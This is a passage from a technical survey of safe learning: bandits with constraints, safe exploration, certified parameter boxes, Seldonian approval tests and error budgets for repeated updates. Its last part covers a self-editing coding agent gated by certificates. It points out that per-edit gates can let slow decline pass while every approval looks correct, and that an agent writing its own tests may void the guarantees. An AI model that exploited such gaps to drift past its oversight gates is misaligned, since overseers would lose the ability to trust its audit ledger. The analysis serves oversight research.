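No algorithm can remove the logarithm while keeping regret at order √T. To show this, Aggarwal compares two limits with the same slope ρ, one that permits a share of 1 and one that permits only 0. Their values differ by ρ at every action, and if ρ is small enough, noise prevents the learner from reliably telling the two apart even after a full run. With σ = 1 and a million rounds, a learner that guarantees a window violation of at most 1,000 has a worst-case regret of at least 4,600. Halving the guaranteed maximum to 500 raises that minimum regret to 92,000. The same bounds hold for net violation, so using that weaker measure does not improve the order of growth.

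### What the noisy record hides from an auditor

An auditor who receives only the actions and the meter readings can't tell a noisy meter from a moving cap any better than the learner can. Suppose the service ran at a share of 0.5 for 10,000 rounds, and the readings were +0.1 about half the time and −0.1 otherwise. If the meter was noisy, the service never broke its limit, but if the cap was moving, it broke the limit in about 5,000 rounds, with a hard violation of about 500. Both explanations fit the record equally well. Any test that raises a false alarm in 5% of runs with the noisy meter will therefore detect the violations in only 5% of runs with the moving cap, and a longer record would not improve that rate.

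Information from outside the record can show whether the meter was wrong or the cap was moving. A log of the caps in force would show this directly. A second meter with independent errors would also work, because the two meters would disagree in about half the rounds if the errors were real and always agree if the cap was moving. An auditor who has to vouch for hard violation should therefore ask for evidence about the meter before running any statistical test on its readings.

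Window violation depends much less on whether the meter is noisy or the cap moves. It is zero with the noisy meter and averages about 12.5 with the moving cap, a small difference next to 500. An auditor who runs the battery calculation on the raw readings gets about 12.5 in both cases, which is nearly right for sizing a reserve.

The auditor should also check which limit a violation bound refers to. Aggarwal discusses a 2026 result by Stradi and colleagues that bounds the positive part of the average limit, so that safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones. With the moving cap, the average limit is x − 0.5, which a service running at 0.5 meets exactly. Its violation by that measure is zero over the whole run, but its hard violation against the caps in force is about 500.

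Some learners stay within a limit in every round with high probability, despite noisy readings. According to Aggarwal, they rely on a fixed limit and on a known action that meets it with some margin. Because the limit is fixed, the learner can treat all variation in repeated readings as error and average it out.

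## Staying inside the limit in every round

The methods that keep a learner within a fixed limit in every round all have it work out how wrong it could be about the limit, shrink the permitted set by that much, and act only inside what is left. As data arrive, the learner's uncertainty falls and the set grows back towards its true size. Until then the learner passes up actions that are in fact safe, so staying within the limit in every round lowers its performance.

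### A safe linear learner, step by step

Give the routing service a different rule. Unchecked work causes harm, such as wrong deliveries, and the expected harm is m times the fast share x. It must not exceed 0.5. The service does not know m, but it knows that m is at most 1. After each round it reads the harm with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The true m is 0.6, so every share up to 0.833 is safe. The service proceeds as follows:

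1. It starts from an action that it knows to be safe. Since m is at most 1, a share of 0.5 meets the limit whatever m turns out to be.
2. It estimates m from its readings and works out which values remain plausible. After n readings at x = 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.1/(0.5√n) = 0.2/√n.
3. It permits only the shares that are safe for every plausible m. If the largest plausible value is M, these are the shares up to 0.5/M.
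4. It plays the best permitted share, takes a new reading and returns to step 2.

The table shows how the permitted set grows if all readings come from x = 0.5, the estimate equals the true value of 0.6, and "plausible" means within two standard errors.

| Readings | Largest plausible m | Largest permitted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.613 | 0.82 |
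| 10,000 | 0.604 | 0.83 |

The first hundred readings add 0.28 to the permitted share, and the next 9,900 add only 0.05.

Two standard errors are too few for a learner that relies on its error bar in every round. At any given moment the true m lies above such a bar with a probability of about 2%, and over thousands of rounds this is likely to happen at some point. Amani and colleagues therefore use a region that contains the true parameter in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For d unknown coefficients its radius is

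β_t = R·√(d·log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S,

where R bounds the noise, L the size of the actions and S the size of the unknown parameter, and λ is a small constant that stabilizes the estimate. In the example, with δ = 5% and λ = 0.01, the margin is about 4.5 standard errors after 100 readings and 5.1 after 10,000. The permitted shares fall to 0.72 and 0.82, a modest price for a guarantee that covers the whole run. But in the up to 5% of runs where the region misses the true value, the learner may play an unsafe share for many rounds before new readings correct it.

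With several coefficients, the learner knows some directions better than others. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, write the shrunken set as all actions x with

estimated cost of x + β_t · (uncertainty about x) ≤ C,

where C is the limit. The uncertainty term is small for actions that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones, so the set grows fastest where the learner has already been.

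### How much regret the caution adds

The algorithm of Amani and colleagues first plays random actions from the small set that is safe under every parameter of size at most S. It is then cautious about the limit but optimistic about the loss, picking the permitted action that would do best under the most favourable plausible parameter. Optimism normally ensures that the learner's forecast is at least as good as the benchmark's true result, but this can fail here because the benchmark may lie outside the shrunken set. Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety".

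The regret bound depends on where the best action lies. If the best action leaves room under the limit, a short first phase is enough to bring it into the permitted set, and the bound is of order √T log T. The phase lengthens with the inverse square of that room, so the operator needs to know at least a lower bound on the room to set the phase's length. Often the best action is exactly on the limit, as it is for a service that always gains from more fast work, and the regret bound is then of order T^(2/3) log T.

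The routing service shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Suppose it samples at 0.5 for n rounds and then fixes its share at the largest one permitted. Each sampling round loses a third of a unit against the best share, and each later round loses about 0.56/√n. Over 10,000 rounds, total regret is lowest with about 400 sampling rounds, at about 390. Over a million rounds, the lowest total is about 8,800. If the service instead keeps learning and always plays the largest share currently permitted, the totals are about 68 and 670, which is growth of order √T. The proof of Amani and colleagues cannot rely on this continued learning because, with several coefficients, the later actions may all point in similar directions and reveal little about the rest of the limit. The proof therefore uses only what the learner found out about the limit in the first phase.

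Moradipari and colleagues achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithms, even when the best action lies on the limit. Their learner also has better information than the earlier one, because it receives noisy readings of the limit itself instead of having to infer the limit from its losses. It uses Thompson sampling, adding a random perturbation to its reward estimate in each round and playing the permitted action with the highest perturbed estimate. The shrunken set makes every option look worse than the benchmark, so they enlarge the perturbations by a factor of 1 + 2LS/C, which is 5 when L = S = 1 and the limit C is 0.5. The regret then has the same order as for Thompson sampling without a limit.

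Khezeli and Bitar treat the distance between the safe start and the limit as a budget for exploration. Their limit is a floor b on the expected reward, and their known action earns at least b₀, which is above b. The learner mixes this action with a random one, giving the random one a weight of at most

ρ = (b₀ − b) / (the largest drop in expected reward possible within the action set).

Even if the random action is as bad as possible, the mixture stays above the floor b. Once the data are informative enough, the learner plays the action that looks best, as long as a cautious estimate of its reward is above b. Regret is of order √T log T. In the simulation, the known action earned 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, so the random action received a weight of 0.224. The expected reward never fell below the floor in 250 runs.

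### Limits that do not follow a straight line

A linear model lets the learner predict the harm at 0.8 from readings at 0.5, which is risky if the model is wrong. Suppose the true harm is 1.2x². At x = 0.5 it equals 0.3, as in the linear case. After 10,000 readings there, a learner that assumes harm is linear permits a share of 0.828, where the true harm is 0.82 and the limit is 0.5. More readings at 0.5 would reduce the learner's estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

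SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, assumes only that the unknown function is smooth. It models the function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an error band for every action. The band widens with distance from the actions already tried. SafeOpt starts with a few actions known to be safe and expands to neighbouring actions whose safety it can certify from those.

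A simplified version without noise uses only a bound on how fast harm can rise as the share increases. Suppose the service knows this bound is 2.4 per unit of share. At a share of 0.5 it measures a harm of 0.3, which is 0.2 below the limit, so it can safely raise the share by 0.2/2.4, to 0.583. There it measures 0.408 and moves to 0.622, then to 0.637, and the shares converge to the true safe maximum of 0.645. The learner never breaks the limit, but it can reach only safe actions connected to its starting point. If shares between 0.7 and 0.8 were unsafe and those above 0.8 safe again, it would never reach the higher safe range.

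Amani and colleagues point out that SafeOpt and its successor have convergence proofs but no regret bounds. An operator can therefore expect the learner to approach a good action eventually, but has no bound on how much reward it loses along the way.

Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2026), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, prove a regret bound of order √T for a broad class of nonlinear costs. Their learner sees a context before each decision, such as a patient's characteristics before it chooses a dose, and must meet the limit for every patient, not just on average. The learner keeps every cost function that fits the past data well enough and permits only decisions that are safe under all of them. It needs no separate exploration phase, because it can try an uncertain action by mixing it with a known safe one. The class of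 candidate cost functions must contain every mixture of its members. The paper shows that without this or some similar structure, low regret can be impossible to guarantee even when the class is small by the usual measure.

### Safe on average and safe in fact

In most of this work, "safe" means that the expected cost stays within the limit. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan limit the expected cost of a randomized decision, so an individual action can exceed the limit. If the limit on the risk of an adverse event is 10%, their guarantee would allow a trial to give a patient a one-in-three chance of getting a dose with a 30% risk and a two-in-three chance of getting a harmless treatment. An auditor who reads "the limit holds in every round" should therefore ask whether it holds for the randomized decision or for the treatment the patient gets.

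Even when the action itself is safe, its outcome may not be. Suppose the errors in the routing example are real fluctuations in harm rather than faults in the meter. At a share of 0.833 the expected harm is exactly 0.5, so the actual harm exceeds 0.5 in about half of all rounds. To keep the actual harm below the limit throughout 10,000 rounds with 95% probability, the standard bound calls for a margin of

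0.1 · √(2 ln(10,000/0.05)) ≈ 0.49.

That leaves room for a fast share of only about 0.01, even if the service knows m exactly.

*Safety by Design* (2026) limits the actual harm in a setting where this is easier, because a smaller action also produces smaller fluctuations. If the harm is x times (0.6 + error), the same calculation permits a share of about 0.46. An action of zero then causes no harm and no fluctuation, so the learner can start there safely. The learner is not given the distribution of the errors, only that their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with a given spread.

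### Lower bounds on the price

*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly complete answer to how much of this penalty a better algorithm could avoid when the learner has a finite list of actions, an adversary chooses the losses, and the costs are random with fixed means. The learner is given one strategy that meets the limit with a margin ρ, along with that strategy's expected cost. In each round it mixes this safe strategy with the one it would otherwise play, giving the safe one just enough weight to keep a cautious estimate of the cost within the limit.

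A small margin between the safe strategy's cost and the limit leaves little room to explore. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.5. At the start, an untried strategy might cost 1. If the safe strategy costs 0, the learner can give the untried one a weight of at most 50%. That maximum falls to 17% if the safe strategy costs 0.4, and to 2% if it costs 0.49.

Their regret bound has two parts, both proportional to 1/ρ. One grows with the difference in loss between the safe strategy and the best lawful one, and the other with the loss of the best lawful strategy. They also prove that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order

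(D/ρ)·√T + √(wT),

where D is the typical size of that difference in loss and w is the average loss of the best lawful strategy. With D = 0.5 and a million rounds, the first term is 1,000 for a margin of 0.5 and 50,000 for a margin of 0.01, ignoring constants. If the safe strategy is already nearly as good as the best one, D is small and safety costs little. They leave open whether the 1/ρ in the other part of their upper bound is necessary.

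*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound on the warm-up period alone. On some problem with just two dimensions and one limit, a learner that stays safe with probability at least 3/4 must, with probability at least 1/2, incur regret of order

(the safe action's loss per round against the best) × min{T, 1/Γ},

where Γ is the slack. With a slack of 0.01, this amounts to about 100 rounds of playing the safe action, ignoring constants. Telling the learner the exact slack does not help. The learner in this theorem receives quantum feedback. It could turn that feedback into ordinary readings by measuring it, so the bound should apply to ordinary learners too.

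Safety constraints also slow down learners whose only goal is to find the best option, regardless of losses during the search. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a telecommunications company that tests power settings on its base stations while maintaining a minimum quality of service. The learner may run each option at a fraction of full strength, and it starts at a level that is safe for all of them. This forced exploration adds a term to the number of samples the learner needs. The term can be large, because at a tenth of full strength the signal shrinks tenfold while the noise stays the same, so the learner needs a hundred times as many samples for the same precision.

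In some problems the price never levels off. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) studies control systems in which the learner does not know the direction of the active limit, and finding out uses up headroom. In one variant, reversing an exploratory action does not restore the headroom but spends it again. The total information the learner can afford is therefore limited, however long it runs. If it must stay safe in both of two possible worlds, with a failure probability of at most 1/T², its average regret per round eventually stays above about

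(g/2)·e^(−β),

where g is a positive constant of the system and β reflects how much the learner can find out. If β is 2, this is about 7% of g in every round, forever. The routing service escapes this problem because its readings at a safe share use nothing up, so it can keep reducing its uncertainty.

### Limits that move

Suppose the cap on the fast share has been 0.5 in every round so far, but the regulator may lower it to 0 in the next round without notice. Only a share of 0 is then certain to be safe, no matter how much past data the learner has. In general, a learner that must be safe in every round has to choose an action that meets every limit that could come next. If the limit can change by any amount, such an action may be useless or may not exist.

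Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, therefore assume that the limit moves slowly. From one round to the next, g changes by at most δ at every action. The learner sees the full loss and limit after each round, and it plans against the last limit tightened by the largest possible step:

x_t = the action that minimizes f_{t−1}(x) subject to g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0.

The proof of safety takes one line. Since the limit can have moved by at most δ,

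g_t(x_t) ≤ g_{t−1}(x_t) + δ ≤ 0.

They also assume that:

- the learner knows a safe first action;
- in every round some action meets the limit with a margin of at least G, which must exceed δ if the tightened limit is to leave any choice;
- the action set is convex and bounded;
- losses and limits are convex and smooth, with bounded slopes, and the losses are strongly convex;
- the losses change by a total of at most V_f over the run, and V_f grows more slowly than T.

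Regret here is measured against the best lawful action in each round, a much more demanding benchmark than a single fixed action. It is of order √((V_f + V_g)·T), where V_g = δT bounds the total movement of the limit. If δ stays fixed as T grows, the bound grows in proportion to T. The bound therefore guarantees low average regret only if the limit moves less per round in longer runs.

With a moving cap, the routing service stays δ below the last cap, so with δ = 0.001 it sends 0.499 down the fast route after a cap of 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 10 units, plus or minus the cap's net movement, against a benchmark that always matches the cap. A service that sent no work down the fast route would lose about 5,000. Ignoring constants, the theorem's bound is 316 for strongly convex losses. The losses in this example are only convex, so the bound rises to (V_f + V_g)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), or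 about 1,000.

Solving the tightened problem exactly in every round can require heavy computation, so Hamoud and colleagues also give a less demanding algorithm that uses a penalty on violation. A penalty that adjusts gradually, as in the long-run methods, would let some unsafe rounds through. When their penalty no longer keeps the action within the tightened limit, it must rise far enough in a single step. When there is slack, it may fall only by small steps. No single step size meets both requirements, so the algorithm uses different step sizes for raising and lowering the penalty.

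Suppose the service's loss is half the squared distance of x from 1, the cap is 0.5 and δ is 0.001. The theorem's upward step is then about 32 times as large as its downward one. If the cap falls to 0.499, the learner overreacts to stay safe, cutting the share from 0.499 to 0.467 for one round before it settles at 0.498. For strongly convex losses, regret is of the same order as with exact planning, but for merely convex losses it worsens to (V_f + V_g)^(1/7)·T^(6/7). In the routing example this is about 3,700, which is not much better than doing nothing.

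A learner that tolerates some violation can take advantage of slow drift without this fixed margin. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) bounds total violation at order √(Tδ) + Tδ, or about 13 for the same drift over 10,000 rounds, compared with zero for Hamoud and colleagues. Hamoud and colleagues also report a 2024 result by Hutchinson and Alizadeh that doesn't limit the size of the changes but requires every change to enlarge the permitted set, so a safe action stays safe.

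### Safety as never doing much worse than a baseline

Some papers call a learner "safe" if it never falls far behind a trusted existing policy, the baseline. This protects the operator's results but does not necessarily protect anyone from harm in a particular round. In the "conservative bandit" version, the learner's total reward must at all times be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. With α = 0.1 and a baseline reward of 1 per round, a learner that follows the baseline for 900 rounds can then earn nothing for the next 100.

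Khezeli and Bitar show that a floor on each round's reward implies the conservative requirement, if the floor is 1 − α times the baseline and the risks allotted to the rounds add up to an acceptable total. The conservative requirement does not imply the per-round floor, and in their simulation a conservative algorithm dropped below the floor early in the run while still meeting the conservative requirement. It also had lower regret at first, because it could explore more freely.

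Under a stricter version, the learner's total loss may exceed the baseline's by at most a constant, however long the run. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) cites a theorem by Lattimore that rules this out under bandit feedback when the baseline is a single fixed action. To keep its loss that close to the baseline's, the learner must play the baseline action almost all the time, so it cannot discover that another action has become better. Its regret against the other actions can then grow in proportion to T.

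They avoid the theorem by requiring a baseline that gives every action some positive probability. The learner starts by following this baseline almost entirely, with a weight of 1/R on its own choices, where R is its normal regret bound. If those choices turn out badly, they lose at most about R × 1/R = 1 unit. Once the data show that the baseline is losing by more than about 2R, the learner doubles its weight and starts a new phase. By then its own choices have beaten the baseline by at least R, and the gains from completed phases offset all but about one unit of the next phase's possible loss. When feedback arrives late, losses not yet reported could make the switch premature, so *Prudent-Banker* raises the threshold to allow for them. The excess loss over the baseline then grows only with the logarithm of the total delay.

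This solution does not carry over to hard limits. A baseline that tries every action will sometimes try prohibited ones, so it cannot be the safe starting point that Khezeli and Bitar need. With full feedback, the learner does not need to try every action. For example, an investor can look up the returns of shares they did not buy. For that case, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, keep the excess over any fixed baseline at order log² T and regret against the best action at order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

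### Who could verify the assumptions

The known safe start is usually the easiest assumption to check, because it can be the operator's existing practice. An outsider can examine its record, if conditions have not changed since. If the operator overstates how safe it is, the error affects every later step. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, exploration could bring the expected reward up to 0.45 below that of the known action. If that action had earned 2.0 rather than 2.24, the expected reward could have fallen to 1.55, well under the floor of 1.79. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan's algorithm discards every cost function that is inconsistent with the stated cost of the safe action, so if that figure is wrong, it discards the true cost function before the first round.

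Someone who understands the process behind the data, such as an engineer or a physician, has to judge whether the true limit belongs to the assumed class of models. Data can sometimes rule the class out. If no candidate cost function fits the record, Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan's algorithm plays the safe action for the rest of the run, and an auditor could treat this as an alarm. But the alarm isn't reliable. In the example with the curved limit, readings at a share of 0.5 fit the straight line perfectly until the learner acts on that line and causes a harm of 0.82. For a large neural network, even listing the models that fit the data is impractical, so its updates need other safeguards.

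A laboratory that calibrates the meter can check the noise bound, and an auditor can estimate the spread from repeated readings of the same action. If the standard deviation is 0.5 but the learner assumes 0.1, its two-standard-error margin covers only 0.4 of a true standard error. At any given moment, the chance that its largest plausible m lies below the true value is then about a third instead of 2%. A constant bias is worse, because repeated readings do not reveal it, and checking for it requires a second, independent instrument. If the meter always reads 0.1 too low, the routing service settles near a share of 1, where the meter reads a harm of 0.5 and the true harm is 0.6.

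Past records cannot establish a bound on drift, because the next change may be larger than any before it. A regulator that controls the limit can commit to a maximum change per round, or announce each new cap before it takes effect so that the learner can plan for it directly. No one can make that commitment for a limit set by weather, wear or a competitor. A false drift bound does the least lasting damage of the four, provided the learner sees each limit afterwards. If the cap falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when the service expected a change of at most 0.001, the service exceeds the cap by 0.199 in that round and returns to safety in the next. Whether one such round is tolerable depends on what the limit protects.

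## Approving or confining each update

The bounds on total violation needed convex losses and limits, and the learners that stay safe in every round needed a limit that was linear, smooth or drawn from a known class. Deep neural networks fit these assumptions poorly. A network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of parameters, and the values that produce safe behaviour need not form a convex set. Confining or approving each update can still provide a guarantee. Confinement certifies a region of parameter values before learning starts and keeps every update inside it. Approval lets the learner propose any change but tests each one before it takes effect.

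### A certified box of parameters

Suppose the routing service sets its fast share to a in quiet hours and to a + b in busy ones, with a cap of 0.5. It currently uses a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The largest box around this point in which every policy is safe lets a range from 0.1 to 0.3 and b from 0 to 0.2. The busy-hour share reaches the cap at the corner where a = 0.3 and b = 0.2. The service can learn by any method without anyone testing later policies against this cap, as long as it moves a and b back to the edge of the box whenever an update takes them outside.

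The box also excludes safe policies. With a = 0.45 and b = 0.02, the share never exceeds 0.47, but the service would still have to reduce a to 0.3. If the cap fell to 0.4, the certificate would no longer apply, because the box was computed for the earlier cap.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, do this for reinforcement learners whose policy is a neural network. The network gives each available action a probability, and once deployed the system always takes the most probable one. Their method has three phases:

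1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state. The method lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
2. Starting from a policy that is safe in all the listed states, it searches for the largest box of parameters around that policy in which every network remains safe.
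3. The learner trains on a new task with an ordinary gradient method. After each step, it clips every parameter to its permitted range.

The second phase is the difficult one because a box contains infinitely many networks, too many to check one at a time. Anisimov and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which carries ranges of values through the layers and gives a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions for every network in the box. If k actions are safe in a state and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), the most probable of them has probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than that, so the network's top choice is safe.

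This test is conservative. With one safe action among five, it requires a probability above 50%, although 25% would be enough if the other four had 18.75% each. The method also applies the strictest threshold to all states, so if some state has three safe actions, the threshold is 75% everywhere. The ranges also widen with each layer, so the certified box may become very small for a large network.

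### What the certificate covers

The main experiment used Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares where the learner must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The learner trained a policy on one map, then adapted it to a second map with the holes in different places. One competing method did nothing to protect the old behaviour, and another, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalized changes to parameters that had mattered on the first map. The table gives averages over ten runs.

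| Method of adaptation | Safe choices in critical states, first map | Safe episodes, first map | Reward, first map | Reward, second map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A few unsafe choices can make most episodes unsafe if they occur in states the learner usually visits. In the other environment, Poisoned Apple, the unprotected and EWC policies chose safely in only 93% of critical states, but all their episodes on the first task were safe because the learner did not visit the states where it would have chosen unsafely. An auditor who watched only episodes would have seen no difference between these policies and the certified one.

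The guarantee applies only to the first task, and the certificate does not account for where the holes are on the second map. All three methods reached the goal on the second map in tests, but the theorem does not guarantee that result. The theorem also assumes that the system takes its most probable action, whereas the training method samples actions at random, so even a certified network can pick an unsafe action while it explores. The box does not preserve performance either. In Poisoned Apple, the reward on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 after adaptation.

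SafeAdapt needs a finite list of states and an exact rule for labelling actions. Every listed state must have a safe action, which excludes situations such as a car too close to an obstacle to brake in time. On grids of up to 64 squares, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record with a modest loss in performance on the new task. Nothing comparable exists for a language model that must refuse dangerous requests, because no one can list all the requests and label the answers.

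### Testing a change before it takes effect

Approval needs no access to the parameters. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose "Seldonian" algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour g and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm a takes a data set D and returns a solution a(D), and its designer must ensure that

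Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over random data sets, so with δ = 5%, at most one in twenty may lead the algorithm to return a solution that breaks the limit. If the algorithm can't certify any candidate, it returns "no solution found" and the existing policy stays in place. An algorithm that always returned this result would satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee does not show that the algorithm is useful.

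Suppose the routing service wants to adopt a new policy whose expected harm must not exceed 0.5, and the harm in each round lies between 0 and 1. It tries the policy in n independent test rounds and approves it if

measured average harm + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ≤ 0.5.

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues use. If the measured average is 0.45 and δ is 5%, the policy passes after about 600 test rounds. With 100 rounds, the average would have to be below 0.38 for the policy to pass.

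Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on data from 43,303 students, predicting their university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

The second experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. Here g compared a new treatment policy with the current one, and the limit was that the new policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard learner often proposed policies that did, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian learner never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

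### One error budget for many updates

The Seldonian guarantee covers one run of the algorithm. If a learner submits a hundred unsafe changes and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, about five will pass. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of approving any unsafe change must set the tests' failure probabilities so that they add up to no more than 5%. If the number of updates is known, these probabilities can be equal. If the updates have no planned end, the probabilities must shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is still at most 5%.

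Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the k-th test the share

δ_k = δ_0/(Z·k·ln²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39,

where δ_0 is the total budget. The constant matters. Sengupta notes that with 2 in place of Z, a choice that looks natural, the shares would add up to 1.69 times the budget and silently void the guarantee.

The table applies this schedule to the routing service with a total budget of 5%. It shows how many test rounds a policy with a measured harm of 0.45 needs in order to pass.

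| Update | Share of the budget | Test rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% | about 700 |
| 10th | 0.026% | about 1,650 |
| 100th | 0.0007% | about 2,400 |
| 1,000th | 0.00003% | about 3,000 |

The share shrinks by a factor of about 100,000, but the test needs only about four times as many rounds. The schedule is practical here because the candidate is well within a fixed limit and the service can run longer tests. If the amount of test data per update were fixed, later candidates would need a larger margin to pass. The calculation also requires fresh data for each test, because a learner that had trained on the test rounds could pass by fitting their peculiarities.

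### Decline through many small approvals

A budget of this kind limits wrong verdicts, but a system can get worse even when every verdict is correct. Tests of medical software usually check whether a new version is "non-inferior", meaning worse by no more than a small margin. If each version may be slightly worse than the last, the losses can add up, which drug researchers call "bio-creep".

Feng, Emerson and Simon wrote *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers update diagnostic software without a new review each time. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if neither figure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose.

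In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Each change was acceptable alone, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version accepted about nine changes, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

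A rule that compares proposals only with the original version can still let the software lose everything it has gained since. In the second simulation, where the proposals alternately improved and deteriorated, this rule approved about 42 changes and ended at 74.9% on both measures. Feng and colleagues instead require each new version to be acceptable against every version approved before it. Their rule accepted about one change in the first simulation and kept both measures within about a point of where they started. In the second, it ended at 79.9%.

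Their rule also has an error budget. Each new set of tests uses part of it, and that part is restored once the tests fall outside a moving window. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals was at most 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps, which would still permit two or three on average over 200 steps. A second version of the rule also restores some of the budget when the maker proves a real improvement, so a maker with a good record can get changes approved faster.

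Cautious approval policies reduce performance when the proposals are good. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the run was 79.0% when the policy approved everything, 77.1% when it compared proposals only with the latest version, and 75.3% under the first of the two stricter rules. Feng and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic policy cannot control errors forever without large losses in performance. They suggest that experts review the whole system every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

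### When the best version keeps changing

These error rates assume that the relative quality of the versions stays roughly constant. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case in which the versions took turns being better and the proposed updates were worse on average. Their strict rule then approved changes at the wrong moments and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for software that was never updated. An approval process can therefore do more harm than freezing the software, even if every update is carefully tested.

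Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, treats the approval policy as an online learner. The learner weights a set of approval strategies, from very cautious to very trusting, and shifts weight towards those that have performed well. Ordinary theorems of this type only compare the learner with the best available sequence of versions, and all the versions may be bad. Feng therefore adds the option to make no prediction, for a fixed penalty c, in which case a doctor would decide without the software.

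The average expected loss over the whole period is then at most c plus a chosen margin. If c, the loss from abstaining, is 0.2 and the margin is 0.05, the average cannot exceed 0.25, however poor the maker's proposals are. The guarantee requires correctly labelled cases in every period and assumes that no version's expected loss changes by more than a known amount between periods, an assumption similar to the drift bound of Hamoud and colleagues. Because the guarantee bounds only the average, patients in some periods may still face an expected loss well above 0.25.

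### An agent that edits itself

Sengupta's agent repairs software and can also change parts of itself. Its language model stays frozen, but the agent can change a small set of weights that select among written strategy hints. It can also change its "harness", which includes the system prompt, the tools and the limits on how many steps it may take. Each round of changes produces a certificate that records the decision and the share of the error budget it used. Possible decisions include accepting a change, rejecting it and the Seldonian "no solution found". The certificates form a ledger that an auditor can read afterwards.

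To test a change to the harness, the agent runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It then computes a cautious lower bound on the average gain, using a confidence sequence, an error bar that stays valid however often the agent looks at it. The change passes if

lower bound on the gain − s·W ≥ −tolerance,

where W is the distance between the reward distributions of the two versions. The factor s reflects how strongly a new version changes the situations the agent will meet. Someone has to choose s in advance, and Sengupta says that no method can estimate it during the run with a guarantee of its own.

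The gate compares each edited version with the one just before it, so any tolerance above zero allows the slow decline that Feng and colleagues describe. A hundred edits could each lose slightly less than the tolerance, and the ledger would show a hundred correct approvals.

Sengupta acknowledges that the theorems behind the gates assume that data and tests come from outside the learner, but this agent generates its own experience, proposes its own changes and writes many of the tests that guide its search. If a theorem's assumptions fail, it no longer guarantees its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Sengupta calls it an "open conjecture" whether the classical guarantees still hold in such a loop.

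The evaluation used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source programs, and used a separate set of tests to check whether each repair worked. The control had the same scaffolding and strategy hints, but all the adaptive algorithms were switched off.

| Base model | Control | With the adaptive algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 34 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |

We can learn little about the harness-edit gate from these figures, because Sengupta left it out of the full runs to save time. One round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other controllers combined. In a separate run with only this gate switched on, GPT-5.5 solved 36 tasks, but the gate accepted no edits. Sengupta says the run therefore used the control configuration and got a lucky draw. If so, two runs of the same configuration differed by seven tasks, more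 than the five-task gain credited to the algorithms. Each figure comes from a single run, so that gain could be due to chance.

The gate's refusals are consistent with its design, which favours safety over progress, but the experiment did not test what happens after the gate approves a change. A simpler check for repairs to the harness did show why measurement is useful. Many proposed code edits failed to apply, and a person would probably have blamed stray formatting marks and removed them. The agent tried this repair on 34 failed edits, found that it fixed none, and did not adopt it.

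### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

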